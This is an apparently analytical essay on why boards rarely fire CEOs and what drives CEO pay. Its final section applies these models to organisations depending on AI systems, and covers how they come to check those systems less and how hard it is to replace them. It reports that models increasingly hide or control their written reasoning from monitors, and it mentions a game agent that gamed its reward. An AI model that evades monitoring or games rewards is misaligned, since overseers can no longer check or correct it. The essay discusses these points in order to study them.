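1 / (1 + t × (2.1 / 6.7)²)

About two-thirds of the board's initial uncertainty about a CEO's ability, measured as variance, remains after 5 years and 40 percent after 15. Bad luck alone would put about one CEO in six at least 6.7 points below expectations in the first year. A shortfall of 6.7 points should lower the board's estimate of ability by only 0.6 points, so a board that waits for more evidence may be acting sensibly.

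Real boards probably learn faster than the boards in Lyman's model, which see only profits. Von Drathen estimated that share prices, private information and operating profits influence a board's view of its CEO in a ratio of 2.3 to 2.1 to 1. If Lyman's boards also had the other two sources, in those proportions, 27 percent of their uncertainty would remain after five years instead of two-thirds. Slow learning would then explain less of the low firing rate, so the costs of firing would have to explain more.

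In a second version of the model, Lyman let entrenchment vary with board independence. The effective cost of replacing a CEO was about 15 percent lower for boards with high independence than for those with low independence (4.0 versus 4.7 percent of assets). The difference was well within the margin of error, and 65 percent of the sample had no data on independence.

The second version also shows that these estimates are sensitive to how companies are grouped. Lyman estimated entrenchment separately for companies with high board independence, low board independence and no board data. Splitting the same companies this way lowered average estimated entrenchment by about a quarter, from 3.7 percent of assets in the main model to about 2.8 percent, and raised the estimated real replacement cost from 0.7 to 1.1 percent.

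### Other estimates of the same costs

In *How Important are Dismissals in CEO Incentives?*, a working paper from the Spanish research institute CEMFI, Remesal (2018) did not classify departures as forced or voluntary in advance. The table compares Remesal's estimate with the others.

| Source | Period | Total cost boards act on (% of assets) | Real cost | Entrenchment cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
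| Taylor | 1970–2006 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| von Drathen | 1999–2008 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Lyman | 1994–2019 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Remesal | CEOs appointed 1993–2013 | 3.4 | Not separated | Not separated |

Entrenchment makes up more than three-quarters of the total in Taylor's and Lyman's estimates, but only about a third in von Drathen's. Part of the difference probably comes from how many departures each study counted as firings. Von Drathen classified 49 percent of departures as forced, about twice Lyman's share, and fitting a model to more firings yields a lower estimate of boards' reluctance to fire.

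In Remesal's model, firing is meant to discourage CEOs from diverting company money, not to find someone more able. The threat can work even if boards rarely carry it out, so a low firing rate need not be a failure. Remesal estimated that boards dismiss only 1.2 percent of CEOs a year for poor performance, and that a dismissal costs the median company $64 million. The cost was 4 percent higher at large companies with fewer independent directors, but at small companies it was higher when boards had more independent directors. The small-company result is hard to explain if the cost mainly reflects directors' loyalty to the CEO.

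*A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching* (Nickerson 2013) explains, without assuming disloyalty, why companies keep unsuitable CEOs. A company may outgrow its CEO, or shrink until it no longer needs someone so talented, but keep the CEO to avoid the cost of switching. Nickerson put that cost at 20 percent of the median company's annual earnings and found that it lowered the company's value by 4.8 percent, mostly because companies and CEOs stayed in poor matches. That loss is larger than the one Taylor attributes to entrenchment, but making boards more independent would do little to reduce it.

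Celentano divided directors' personal cost of firing a CEO into a part that all directors share and a part that depends on the share of the board that is not independent. The second part grows with the square of that share, so cutting the share from 40 to 20 percent reduces this part by three-quarters. In a simulation without the second part, shareholders gained because CEO pay fell. But profitability also fell, because boards had less reason to monitor.

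### Replacement costs that boards could reduce

The real replacement cost depends partly on how well the board has prepared. Celentano and Mello (2024), in *Why Do Firms Often Not Have a CEO Succession Plan?*, searched US companies' filings from 1998 to 2018 for mentions of CEO succession planning. By this measure, companies had a plan only 34 percent of the time. Profits fell much less around a firing if the company had a plan, especially if it promoted an insider. Better-run companies may be more likely to plan, so this does not prove that the plans caused the difference.

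Celentano and Mello then estimated a model in which a succession plan reduces the real cost of turnover by up to a third and makes the board's assessment of a successor 25 percent more accurate. The model can explain why so few companies have a plan only if boards act as if adopting one costs 4 percent of assets, although profits did not fall noticeably after companies adopted one. Celentano and Mello suggest that directors dislike the unpaid work and fear that the CEO will see planning as a sign of lost confidence and retaliate. In their simulations, requiring every company to have a plan raised shareholder value by 3.1 percent.

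Some of what Taylor and Lyman count as a real cost may therefore come from the board's own reluctance. A board that doesn't plan because it fears upsetting the CEO makes a later firing more expensive, and can then truthfully say that firing the CEO would cost shareholders a lot. But the 4 percent figure has the same weakness as the entrenchment estimates, because Celentano and Mello infer it from boards' inaction. If many boards plan without mentioning it in filings, the true figure is lower.

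### What else the entrenchment cost may include

The entrenchment cost is whatever remains after the model accounts for ability, learning and the measured drop in profits. It therefore includes any good reason to keep a CEO that the model leaves out, and any mistake in counting firings.

Errors in counting firings could make a large difference. Taylor's model is meant to explain a firing rate of 2 percent, but Jenter and Lewellen estimated that poor performance leads 4.4 to 6.4 percent of CEOs to leave each year. If all of those departures were firings, and the model's benchmark stayed at 13 percent, the gap would shrink from 11 points to between 7 and 9. Some of those CEOs chose to leave, so the true gap is probably larger. Remesal's estimate was only 1.2 percent, below Taylor's figure. Remesal inferred dismissals partly from how the risk of departure changes with tenure, while Jenter and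 Lewellen compared companies that did well and badly. Neither study classified departures as forced or voluntary in advance, yet their estimates differ widely, so avoiding those labels does not remove the uncertainty about how many CEOs boards push out.

Lyman assumes that retirements are unrelated to performance, and reports that voluntary departures had no statistical relationship to a CEO's cumulative record. Jenter and Lewellen found that such departures were about twice as common among the worst performers as among the best. They measured performance by recent share returns, while Lyman used a CEO's whole record of profits, which could easily hide a response to the last few years. If Jenter and Lewellen are right, Lyman's model treats some disguised firings as ordinary retirements and overstates entrenchment.

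The models of Taylor, von Drathen and Lyman also assume that a CEO's ability never changes, but boards respond mainly to recent results, as they would if ability did change. Suppose a CEO is worse than the likely successor by 0.6 percent of assets a year and would otherwise stay for five years. If the gap is permanent, keeping the CEO costs 3 percent of assets, more than Taylor's estimate of 1.3 percent for the real cost of replacement. If the gap halves every year as the company and the CEO adjust, the loss is only about 1.2 percent, and shareholders are better off keeping the CEO. A researcher who assumed fixed ability would mistake that decision for entrenchment. Changing ability could also give boards more reasons to fire, because good CEOs may become unsuitable.

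Von Drathen assumes that a company bears the whole cost of firing its CEO in the quarter of the firing, so the model would count the loss of a major customer a year later as entrenchment rather than as a real cost. The models also assume an unlimited supply of equally promising successors. One company might find a good successor easily, but if S&P 500 companies together hired 55 more CEOs a year, the average quality of new CEOs could fall.

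Even so, directors do seem to bear personal costs when they fire a CEO. Board Agenda's *Sacking a CEO can harm a board director's career* (2025) describes research which found that in some circumstances outsiders take a forced exit as a sign that the board failed to monitor the CEO. This complicates Taylor's suggestion that concern for their reputations makes directors of large companies more willing to act. *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* (2017), much like Warther's model, assumes that directors who vote against a CEO and lose may suffer for it. The personal cost would then depend on how many other directors had already agreed to act, which a single average does not show.

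An average also leaves out differences between CEOs. *Family CEOs, Turnover, and Firm Performance* (Hamilton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) found that boards almost never forced out CEOs who had succeeded a relative or had other family ties to the company's leadership. Boards were much more willing to fire outsiders, especially early in their tenure.

Taylor, von Drathen and Lyman all found that boards are more reluctant to fire CEOs than the real costs would justify. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three assume that a CEO's ability is fixed and use similar rules to identify firings. Some entrenchment is likely at the average company, but Taylor's estimate of its size is probably too high for recent boards.

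### Would shareholders want to eliminate it?

The 3 percent gain in Taylor's model assumes that nothing else changes when boards become more willing to fire CEOs. In a post also titled *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, Taylor explains that entrenchment hurts shareholders once they have a CEO they would rather replace, but the model cannot show whether it hurts them overall. Shareholders might accept a friendly board from the start to attract a talented CEO.

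Raising the firing rate from 2 to 13 percent a year would cut a new CEO's expected time in the job from about nine years to four and a half, if another 9 percent of CEOs left each year for other reasons. Taylor points to research showing that fired CEOs who go on to run another company typically run one that is 90 percent smaller. He expects that with less job security, fewer people would want the job and those who took it might avoid worthwhile risks. Either effect would reduce the 3 percent gain, and a large enough one could turn it into a loss.

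## Whether high pay reflects power or competition

A CEO with leverage over the board can use it to get more money as well as a safer job, so pay is a second, imperfect measure of that leverage. In the bargaining model, boards give up independence before money, so a CEO could have a lot of influence without unusually high pay. And if companies compete for a few very able people, pay will be high even if no CEO has influence over a board.

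### The managerial power view

Bebchuk and Fried (2005), summarizing their 2004 book *Pay without Performance*, argue that boards do not bargain with CEOs over pay as they would with a stranger. A director who resists the CEO's pay risks souring their relationship and perhaps losing the board seat, while agreeing costs the director almost nothing. A director who owns 0.01 percent of the shares bears only $1,000 of a $10 million overpayment. Many boards also aim to pay at least the median for similar companies, which pushes the median up.

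In their account, the main limit on pay is outrage. Directors who approve a package that outsiders find indefensible risk public embarrassment and may lose shareholders' support in a takeover fight. CEOs and boards therefore prefer pay that outsiders are less likely to notice. Pensions were a good example, because companies did not have to publish their dollar value before the Securities and Exchange Commission tightened the disclosure rules in 2006. Bebchuk and Robert Jackson estimated the pensions of S&P 500 CEOs who had recently left or were near retirement. The median pension was worth $15 million, about a third of everything else the CEO had earned in the job. Counting pensions raised the fixed, salary-like share of pay from 16 to 39 percent.

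Bebchuk and Fried also point to gifts that boards make to CEOs they are pushing out. When Jill Barad resigned under pressure from the toy company Mattel, her contract entitled her to a $26.4 million termination payment. The board also forgave a $4.2 million loan and gave her another $3.3 million in cash, though it was not obliged to do either.

The statistical evidence that power raises pay is that CEOs with more power earn more than other CEOs, not that CEO pay is high. Pay is 20 to 40 percent higher when the CEO also chairs the board, and the CEO's non-salary pay is 12 to 14 percent lower when the largest outside shareholder's stake doubles. But boards often make a CEO chair after a run of good results, so some of the difference may reflect ability. Core, Guay and Thomas, in *Is US CEO Compensation Inefficient*, accept that powerful CEOs get more pay, but argue that many contracts are written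 with this power in mind and limit what it costs shareholders, and so may still be the best that shareholders can get.

### Pay for luck

If CEOs largely control their own pay, they may get raises for results they did not cause. In theory, a contract written in shareholders' interest should ignore any luck that the board can observe, because rewarding luck makes the CEO's income riskier without giving them a reason to work harder. Oil companies provide a good test, since their CEOs do not control the world oil price. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) found that oil CEOs' pay rose as much when a higher oil price raised the company's value as when the value rose for other reasons.

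Davis and Hausman (2018), in *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?*, repeated the test with 78 American oil and gas companies from 1992 to 2016. When oil prices raised a company's value by 10 percent, executives' pay rose by about 2 percent, or $160,000 for a CEO earning $8 million. The effect was larger at companies with more insiders on the board. Pay also rose more when oil prices went up than it fell when they went down.

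Competition for CEOs could also explain pay for luck, which weakens it as evidence of power. If a higher oil price makes a company more valuable, good decisions there are worth more too, so competing employers should be willing to pay more for a good CEO. This explanation is less convincing for oil than for most industries, because oil companies seldom hire CEOs from outside. It also does not explain why pay for luck is greater at companies whose boards have more insiders, which is the evidence that best fits the power view.

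Boards' slow learning about CEO ability can also produce pay for luck. Lyman estimates that about one in four CEOs near the 90th percentile of pay is less able than the average replacement, because boards mistook good luck for skill. But this mistake should be easier to avoid at an oil company, because the board can look up the oil price.

### How a tiny difference in talent can be worth millions

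*Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) gives the leading market explanation. In the paper's model, a better CEO raises a company's value by a certain percentage, so talent is worth more dollars at a larger company.

Suppose companies worth $100 billion and $10 billion are choosing between two CEOs, and the better one would add 0.1 percent more to the value of either company. That difference is worth $100 million to the large company and $10 million to the small one. The large company can hire the better CEO by offering just over $10 million more than the other CEO earns, since the small company will not go higher. In a market with hundreds of companies, each has to outbid the next-largest, and the premiums add up from the smallest company to the largest.

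With the values that Gabaix and Landier consider most realistic, the model gives

pay = D × (size of a typical large company)^(2/3) × (size of the CEO's own company)^(1/3)

where D is a constant that depends on how talent is distributed. A CEO whose company is eight times as large as another earns twice as much. But if every large company becomes eight times as large, every CEO's pay also rises eightfold, because all the rival bidders can afford more. From 1980 to 2003, the average value of the 500 largest US companies rose about sixfold after inflation, and so did CEO pay. Gabaix and Landier note that if growing power explained the whole increase, the average CEO would be "stealing" about 80 percent of their pay.

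In the model, a very small difference in talent is enough to produce a large difference in pay. Replacing the 250th-best CEO with the best would raise a company's value by only 0.016 percent, yet the best earns more than six times as much. The Wilson Quarterly's *Worth Every Penny* points out that 0.016 percent is $80 million at a company worth $500 billion. At a company worth $25 billion, it is only $4 million. Taylor estimated the real cost of replacing a CEO at a company of roughly that size at about $300 million. If both figures are right, such a CEO is hard to replace mainly because of the disruption, not because of rare talent.

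Gabaix and Landier inferred the 0.016 percent difference in talent from pay by assuming that competition sets pay, so the figure is not independent evidence that CEOs earn their pay. "Talent" in the matching model is what employers expect of a CEO based on their record, and boards may be unable to tell in advance which of two similar candidates will turn out far better. The small figure may therefore be compatible with Taylor's finding that CEOs' abilities differ by several percent of assets a year.

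The model fits newer data well. *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, by Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, reports that company values fell by 17 percent and CEO pay by 28 percent between 2007 and 2009. Over the next two years, values rose by 19 percent and pay by 22 percent. The model fits older data less well, because executive pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970 although companies grew. It also fails for Japan in the 1980s, where company values soared but CEO pay rose much less.

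Power has some effect even in Gabaix and Landier's own data. Among companies of the same size, pay was about 6 percent higher at those scoring one standard deviation higher on an index of 24 provisions that restrict shareholders' rights. Competition can also spread overpayment, because if a few badly governed companies pay too much, well-governed ones may have to match them to keep their CEOs. A board that bargains honestly could then still pay more because of other CEOs' power.

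### Comparing chief executives with other high earners

In *Executive Compensation and Corporate Governance in the United States*, the economist Steven Kaplan compares CEOs with high earners who have no board to influence. In 2010 the average S&P 500 CEO received about $10 million, roughly twice the average income of the top 0.1 percent of US taxpayers, and the ratio had been about the same in 1994. The 25 highest-earning hedge fund managers regularly made more than all 500 CEOs combined. Average CEO pay had fallen 46 percent since 2000, after inflation.

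How much CEO pay has risen relative to other high incomes depends on the comparison group and the starting date. Naked Capitalism's *New Study Debunks Myth That Exorbitant CEO Pay Results from "Talent"* (2015) quotes a study that compared CEOs with the top 0.1 percent of wage earners, excluding investment income. CEOs earned 5.84 times as much as this group in 2013, up from 3.18 times between 1947 and 1979. Their pay has therefore grown faster than that of other highly paid employees since the 1970s, although it roughly kept pace with the incomes of the richest taxpayers after the early 1990s. Neither comparison establishes whether power or competition was the cause.

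Kaplan also finds that the companies of the fifth of CEOs who took home the most had beaten their industries by 60 percent over three years, while the companies of the fifth who took home the least had trailed theirs by almost 20 percent. This is good evidence that CEOs' income depends on results. But shares and options gain value automatically when the share price rises, so the finding does not show that boards granted the right number of them.

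Kaplan takes a stronger argument against the power view from the economist Kevin Murphy. CEO pay soared in the 1990s, when boards were becoming more independent, and the largest increases went to CEOs hired from outside, who had no power yet over the directors negotiating with them. Bebchuk and Fried reply that directors know a new CEO will soon influence their board seats and pay, and do not want the talks to fail in public. That could explain why outsiders get generous offers, but not why their pay rose faster than that of insiders who already had influence.

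The growth of companies explains the rise in average CEO pay since 1980 better than growing CEO power does. Power is more useful for explaining why CEOs of similar companies earn different amounts, and why boards hid pensions or gave gifts to CEOs who had failed.

### Half of the good news and none of the bad

Taylor (2013), in *CEO Wage Dynamics*, measured bargaining power by how pay changes when investors revise their opinion of a CEO. If a good year raises a CEO's expected contribution to next year's profits by $10 million and the CEO then gets a $5 million raise, the CEO has captured half the gain. Taylor estimated that the average CEO captures about half, which suggests that CEOs and shareholders have roughly equal bargaining power.

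Celentano, by contrast, estimated that boards have only 5.9 percent of the bargaining power. The two studies measure different things because Celentano relied heavily on the level of pay and Taylor on changes in it. A CEO who negotiated a very high starting salary and then received half of each later gain would seem dominant by Celentano's method but not by Taylor's.

Taylor found that the average CEO takes no pay cut after bad news, and shareholders bear the whole loss. This could reflect the CEO's power, but it could also be insurance. A CEO who dislikes risk may accept lower pay at the start in return for a promise that it will never fall. Taylor found the same pattern at companies with high institutional ownership, which supports the insurance explanation because governance is probably stronger at those companies.

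Whatever the reason, the decision to dismiss a CEO matters more when pay never falls. If a CEO's expected contribution drops by $10 million a year and pay stays the same, shareholders lose the full $10 million each year until the CEO improves or leaves.

### Higher pay for a less secure job

If CEOs simply used their power to get what they wanted, the most powerful would have both the highest pay and the safest jobs. In a competitive market, companies would have to pay more to fill jobs with a higher risk of dismissal. Peters and Wagner (2014), in *The Executive Turnover Risk Premium*, found that pay rises by about 7 percent for each percentage point of extra dismissal risk. For a CEO earning $5 million, a rise in the yearly risk from 2 to 4 percent would add about $700,000 in pay. *Was Adam Smith right?* (2016) reports a lower premium of 3 percent per point.

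To separate dismissal risk from ability, Peters and Wagner used differences in risk that CEOs did not cause. When an industry changes quickly, a board is more likely to need a different kind of leader, however good the current one is. Peters and Wagner controlled for company size, governance and several signs of skill, but volatile industries may also need rarer skills that the data do not capture.

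Peters and Wagner rightly conclude that their evidence contradicts a simple model in which power determines pay. But their method deliberately excludes the job security that CEOs obtain through influence, so it cannot show how that security affects pay. Bebchuk and Fried cite a study of companies that adopted takeover defenses. The CEOs of these companies already earned more than the market rate, and their pay rose further afterward, although a safer job should have let shareholders pay them less. Companies choose their own defenses, so the study does not prove that the added protection caused the raises.

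Entrenchment can also raise pay when the board bargains sensibly. In Lyman's model, a CEO can secretly divert company resources, and the board can discourage this with performance pay or the threat of dismissal. If firing is costly, the threat is weak and the board must rely more on pay. Lyman estimates that removing entrenchment would cut average pay by 9.1 percent, or about $575,000 for the average CEO in the data. Entrenchment adds about $907,000 a year to the pay of CEOs in the top fifth of ability, but only $45,000 for those in the bottom fifth.

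However, Lyman assumes that CEOs do not mind risk and so need no extra pay for a less secure job. Peters and Wagner's estimate implies that an increase of only 1.3 percentage points in the yearly risk of dismissal would raise pay enough to cancel the 9.1 percent saving, while the lower estimate implies an increase of about 3 points. In Taylor's model of dismissals, removing entrenchment raises the firing rate by 11 points. Shareholders might therefore pay CEOs more if boards became much more willing to fire them.

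### Elon Musk's pay at Tesla

Most bargaining over CEO pay is private, but much of the bargaining between Tesla and its CEO, Elon Musk, has been public. In 2018 the board granted Musk stock options worth up to about $56 billion if Tesla met targets for its market value and operations. Shareholders approved the award, but one of them sued. In January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery canceled it, finding that Musk had controlled the process and that directors with close ties to him had hardly negotiated. She also asked whether Tesla had needed the award to keep him, since he already owned about 22 percent of the company and gained about $11 billion from every $50 billion increase in its value.

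Shareholders approved the 2018 award again in June 2024, but McCormick refused to restore it. The Delaware Supreme Court restored it in December 2025, ruling that canceling the whole award was an improper remedy that left Musk unpaid for six years of work.

In January 2024, while the case continued, Musk wrote that he would rather build AI and robotics products outside Tesla unless he had about 25 percent of the votes. In October 2025 Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, warned shareholders that he might leave if they rejected a new award. They approved the award, worth up to $1 trillion, the next month, according to NBR's *Tesla shareholders say yes to Elon Musk's $1.8tr pay package* (2025), whose headline uses New Zealand dollars. To earn all of it, Musk must meet operational targets and raise Tesla's market value to $8.5 trillion, about six times its level at the time, according to International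 Business Times' *Musk's $1 Trillion Pay Package Requires Tesla Stock to Grow Roughly Sixfold* (2026).

The expected cost is much lower than the headline figure. Tesla valued the award at $132.3 billion when it made the grant, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts CEO Elon Musk's 2025 Stock Awards at $158.36 Billion* (2026). The rest of the $158.36 billion was an interim award that later became void. Musk received no cash and unlocked no shares in 2025.

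The Irish Times' *Musk's trillion-dollar pay deal has a convenient escape clause* (October 2026) reports that a takeover of Tesla, even by an affiliated company, could trigger a huge payout even if Musk missed the operational targets. The same month, Musk said that Tesla merging with SpaceX, his rocket company, would be a good idea. He would have interests on both sides of such a deal. SpaceX then formed a special committee to evaluate a merger, and Tesla formed its own to explore closer ties, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*.

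Power and competition each explain part of Musk's pay at Tesla. Musk had other companies to run, so his threat to leave was more believable than most CEOs' would be, and paying to keep him could be good for shareholders. But McCormick's findings about the 2018 negotiations closely match what Bebchuk and Fried describe. Their idea that outrage limits pay fits less well, since the amounts were enormous, public and approved by shareholders three times. Musk stayed for nearly two years after the court canceled his award, but this is weak evidence that he would have stayed without it, because he was appealing and could expect the board to offer him something else.

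Musk demanded votes as well as money, and the award pays him in shares, which carry votes. For a CEO who already has tens of billions of dollars, protection from removal may be more valuable than the money.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

An ideal test would change a board's power over its CEO without changing the CEO's talent or other job offers. The 2003 listing rules on board independence came close to this. Chhaochharia and Grinstein (2009), in *CEO Compensation and Board Structure*, found that CEO pay fell by 17 percent more at companies that had to change their boards than at those that already complied. But Guthrie, Sokolowsky and Wan (2012), in *CEO Compensation and Board Structure Revisited*, traced about three-quarters of that difference to two of the 865 companies. The rules seem to have affected dismissals more than pay.

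Job offers would provide another test, since CEOs should be able to earn about as much elsewhere if competition sets their pay. The poor job prospects of departing CEOs cast doubt on this, but they do not prove that CEOs are overpaid, because a CEO may have skills that are valuable only at their current company.

Nguyen and Nielsen found that shareholders lost more, on average, from a CEO's sudden death when the CEO had been unusually well paid. This favors the view that competition explains high pay in general, but individual CEOs could still be heavily overpaid.

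The most useful evidence would be a record of the offers CEOs turned down. Researchers could then check whether raises followed a real offer from another company, and whether raises without an offer were larger when the CEO had helped choose the board. Companies do not have to disclose such offers, and a board that wants to justify a large raise has an incentive to believe that its CEO is about to leave.

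## What this implies about replacing a trusted AI system

Many organizations now rely on AI systems for work that used to need skilled people, and they are usually free to stop using a system whenever they like. The evidence on CEOs suggests how that freedom could lose much of its value:

1. An AI system does good work for a long time, so its users come to trust it.
2. Because they trust it, they check its work less.
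3. They build other software and working habits around it and let the alternatives lapse, so replacing it becomes more expensive.
4. They keep the right to replace the system but are less able to do so, because they notice problems later and pay more to act on them.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft discharge letters. After a year with few errors, the doctors only skim the drafts. The hospital connects the system to its patient records and stops training clerks to write the letters. If the system then begins to leave out drug allergies, the doctors may take weeks to notice, and the hospital may take months to replace the system. Each earlier decision could have been sensible at the time.

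### Who has made the argument and who disputes it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about society as a whole. They expect competition to push companies into handing decisions to AI, and think those that keep strict human oversight could become uncompetitive. People and companies would also invest less in skills they expect AI to take over, which would make it harder to go back. In this account, a company may stop checking a system it does not trust because its competitors have stopped checking theirs. Dependence on AI in general also differs from dependence on one system, since a company that changed its AI supplier every month could still be unable to manage without AI.

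*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But rapid progress should make any single system easier to replace, because better successors keep appearing.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare AI design to the principal-agent problem. Designers cannot specify everything they want from an AI system, just as a contract cannot cover every situation. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle around the targets without finishing the race. People who sign incomplete contracts often plan to renegotiate them later, much as AI designers plan to revise a system's goals, and both plans depend on keeping the ability to make changes.

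The economist Robin Hanson disputes a more alarming version of the argument in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had feared that more capable AI could gradually leave humans without control. Hanson replies that researchers studying principals and agents have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble. Most of their models assume perfectly rational agents, yet the principal's losses are usually modest. Hanson also doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off with more capable advisers.

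Hanson's reply is less effective against the four-step argument, which doesn't depend on the system being smarter than its users. He accepts that agents are harder to manage when, among other things, they have hidden information, are hard to replace, or can easily coordinate. Reduced checking would produce the first of these conditions, and growing dependence would produce the second.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson responded that economists' models rarely include agents more intelligent than their principals, and that small changes in assumptions can change the results. Reassuring and alarming findings from those models therefore do not transfer easily to AI. The same caution applies to Hermalin's monitoring model, used below. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) is more optimistic about the comparison and uses both the economics and the law of agency to analyze AI agents.

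### The monitoring model applied to an AI system

In Hermalin's model, a board looks more closely at its CEO when it expects to learn something that might change its decision. Each part of the model has a rough counterpart for AI.

| Part of the model | Chief executive | AI system | What makes replacement less likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived ability | Company results | Results on the user's tasks | Better results |
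| Certainty | A few years of noisy results | Often thousands of completed tasks | A longer record |
| Cost of checking | Directors' time and effort | Expert reviewers and monitoring software | A higher cost |
| Overseer's diligence | Directors' independence and incentives | Staff time and pressure from competitors | Less diligence |
| Alternative | The likely successor | A rival or newer model, less the cost of switching | A worse alternative |

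The earlier worked example shows how much each part could matter. Its CEO started with an estimated ability 0.5 above a replacement's and a 7.2 percent chance of dismissal. The next table applies the same formulas to an AI system with the same starting values.

| Change | Chance of replacement |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7.2% |
| Checking costs twice as much | 3.6% |
| Checks are half as precise | 3.6% |
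| Switching costs rise by 0.5 | 0.6% |
| A rival system improves by 0.5 | 42% |
| A rival improves by 0.5 and checking costs twice as much | 21% |

These percentages depend on invented starting values and are not forecasts. In this example, dependence protects the system more than the cost of checking does, and a better rival can outweigh a doubling of that cost. If the rival improved by more than 0.5, the user would expect to gain by switching even without another check.

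Hermalin's assumption that ability never changes fits AI better than it fits people. A version of an AI model does not change unless someone alters it, so its old results remain informative as long as the tasks stay the same. But users may extend their trust to the same developer's new version, which has no record of its own.

The bargaining step is harder to apply to AI systems, because a system might not negotiate for a friendlier overseer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that people do not normally think of machines as bargaining with their designers. The comparison doesn't depend much on bargaining, though. In the worked example for CEOs, the improved record alone accounted for about nine-tenths of the fall in dismissal risk.

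### Checking is becoming harder in some ways

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before their release. Much of today's monitoring relies on a model's "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem before acting. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they are better able to control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. Other methods cannot yet fully replace the chain of thought as a source of evidence.

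The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), similarly finds that improvements in a model's initial training help it reason without writing anything down. The researchers expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent, although they measured this only with imperfect proxies.

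In the monitoring model, these trends make checks more expensive or less precise, but they mostly affect checks for harmful or unintended behavior. A doctor can still compare a discharge letter with the patient's record, no matter how the system wrote it. Developers also commonly use one AI system to monitor another, which could make routine checks much cheaper than human review.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

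In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a popular model in its chatbot ChatGPT, with the newer GPT-5. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

Some users were still campaigning to save GPT-4o eight months later, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reports in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that others could run it. OpenAI had scheduled the earliest version for removal on October 23 from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. The remaining versions are due to follow on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). That is about 17 months after the first withdrawal.

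The August reversal somewhat resembles Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, because in both cases supporters outside the boardroom changed the outcome. But OpenAI could offer the old and new models side by side, whereas a company normally has one CEO. The concession was therefore easy to make, and it delayed the model's removal from ChatGPT by only about six months. GPT-4o's popularity also did not stop OpenAI from retiring other popular models. In November 2026 it set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, although some users complained that the replacement was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

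The case is better evidence of attachment than of dependence. It also involves a developer retiring its own product, which is easier than a customer removing a product built into its work.

### Seven months to remove Claude from the Pentagon

The US Defense Department's break with Anthropic is a much better test. In late 2024, Anthropic's Claude became the first AI model to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified use, and for some time it was the only large language model publicly known to operate on classified networks. The Pentagon later demanded the freedom to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons.

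On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and allowed six months to switch to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Anthropic's Claude was still used during the war with Iran. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, who oversees the Pentagon's AI, expected it to take over a month just to start moving those operations to other products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

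Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on September 10 that the move off Anthropic was about 90 percent complete, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The Pentagon had missed its end-of-August target because Claude was part of several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's story. The process took just over seven months.

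Installing a different model was the easiest part of replacing Claude at the Pentagon. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that staff had to disconnect each integration separately and that any successor needed security approval. Users also had to learn the new model's weaknesses. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies people's overreliance on machines, worried that users would look for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Users could therefore be worst at catching errors just after a replacement, when checking matters most.

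The Pentagon had the right to drop Claude throughout the dispute, but needed seven months to do it. The courts disagreed about the blacklisting, but not about this right. Judge Rita Lin blocked the wider measures against Anthropic in August but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). In September, an appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation in a separate case.

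Michael thinks the department was wrong to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. He also said that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so his account is weak evidence that the department lost little by switching. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. That comparison is not a fair test of the models either, because the government platform lacked features such as the ability to build AI agents.

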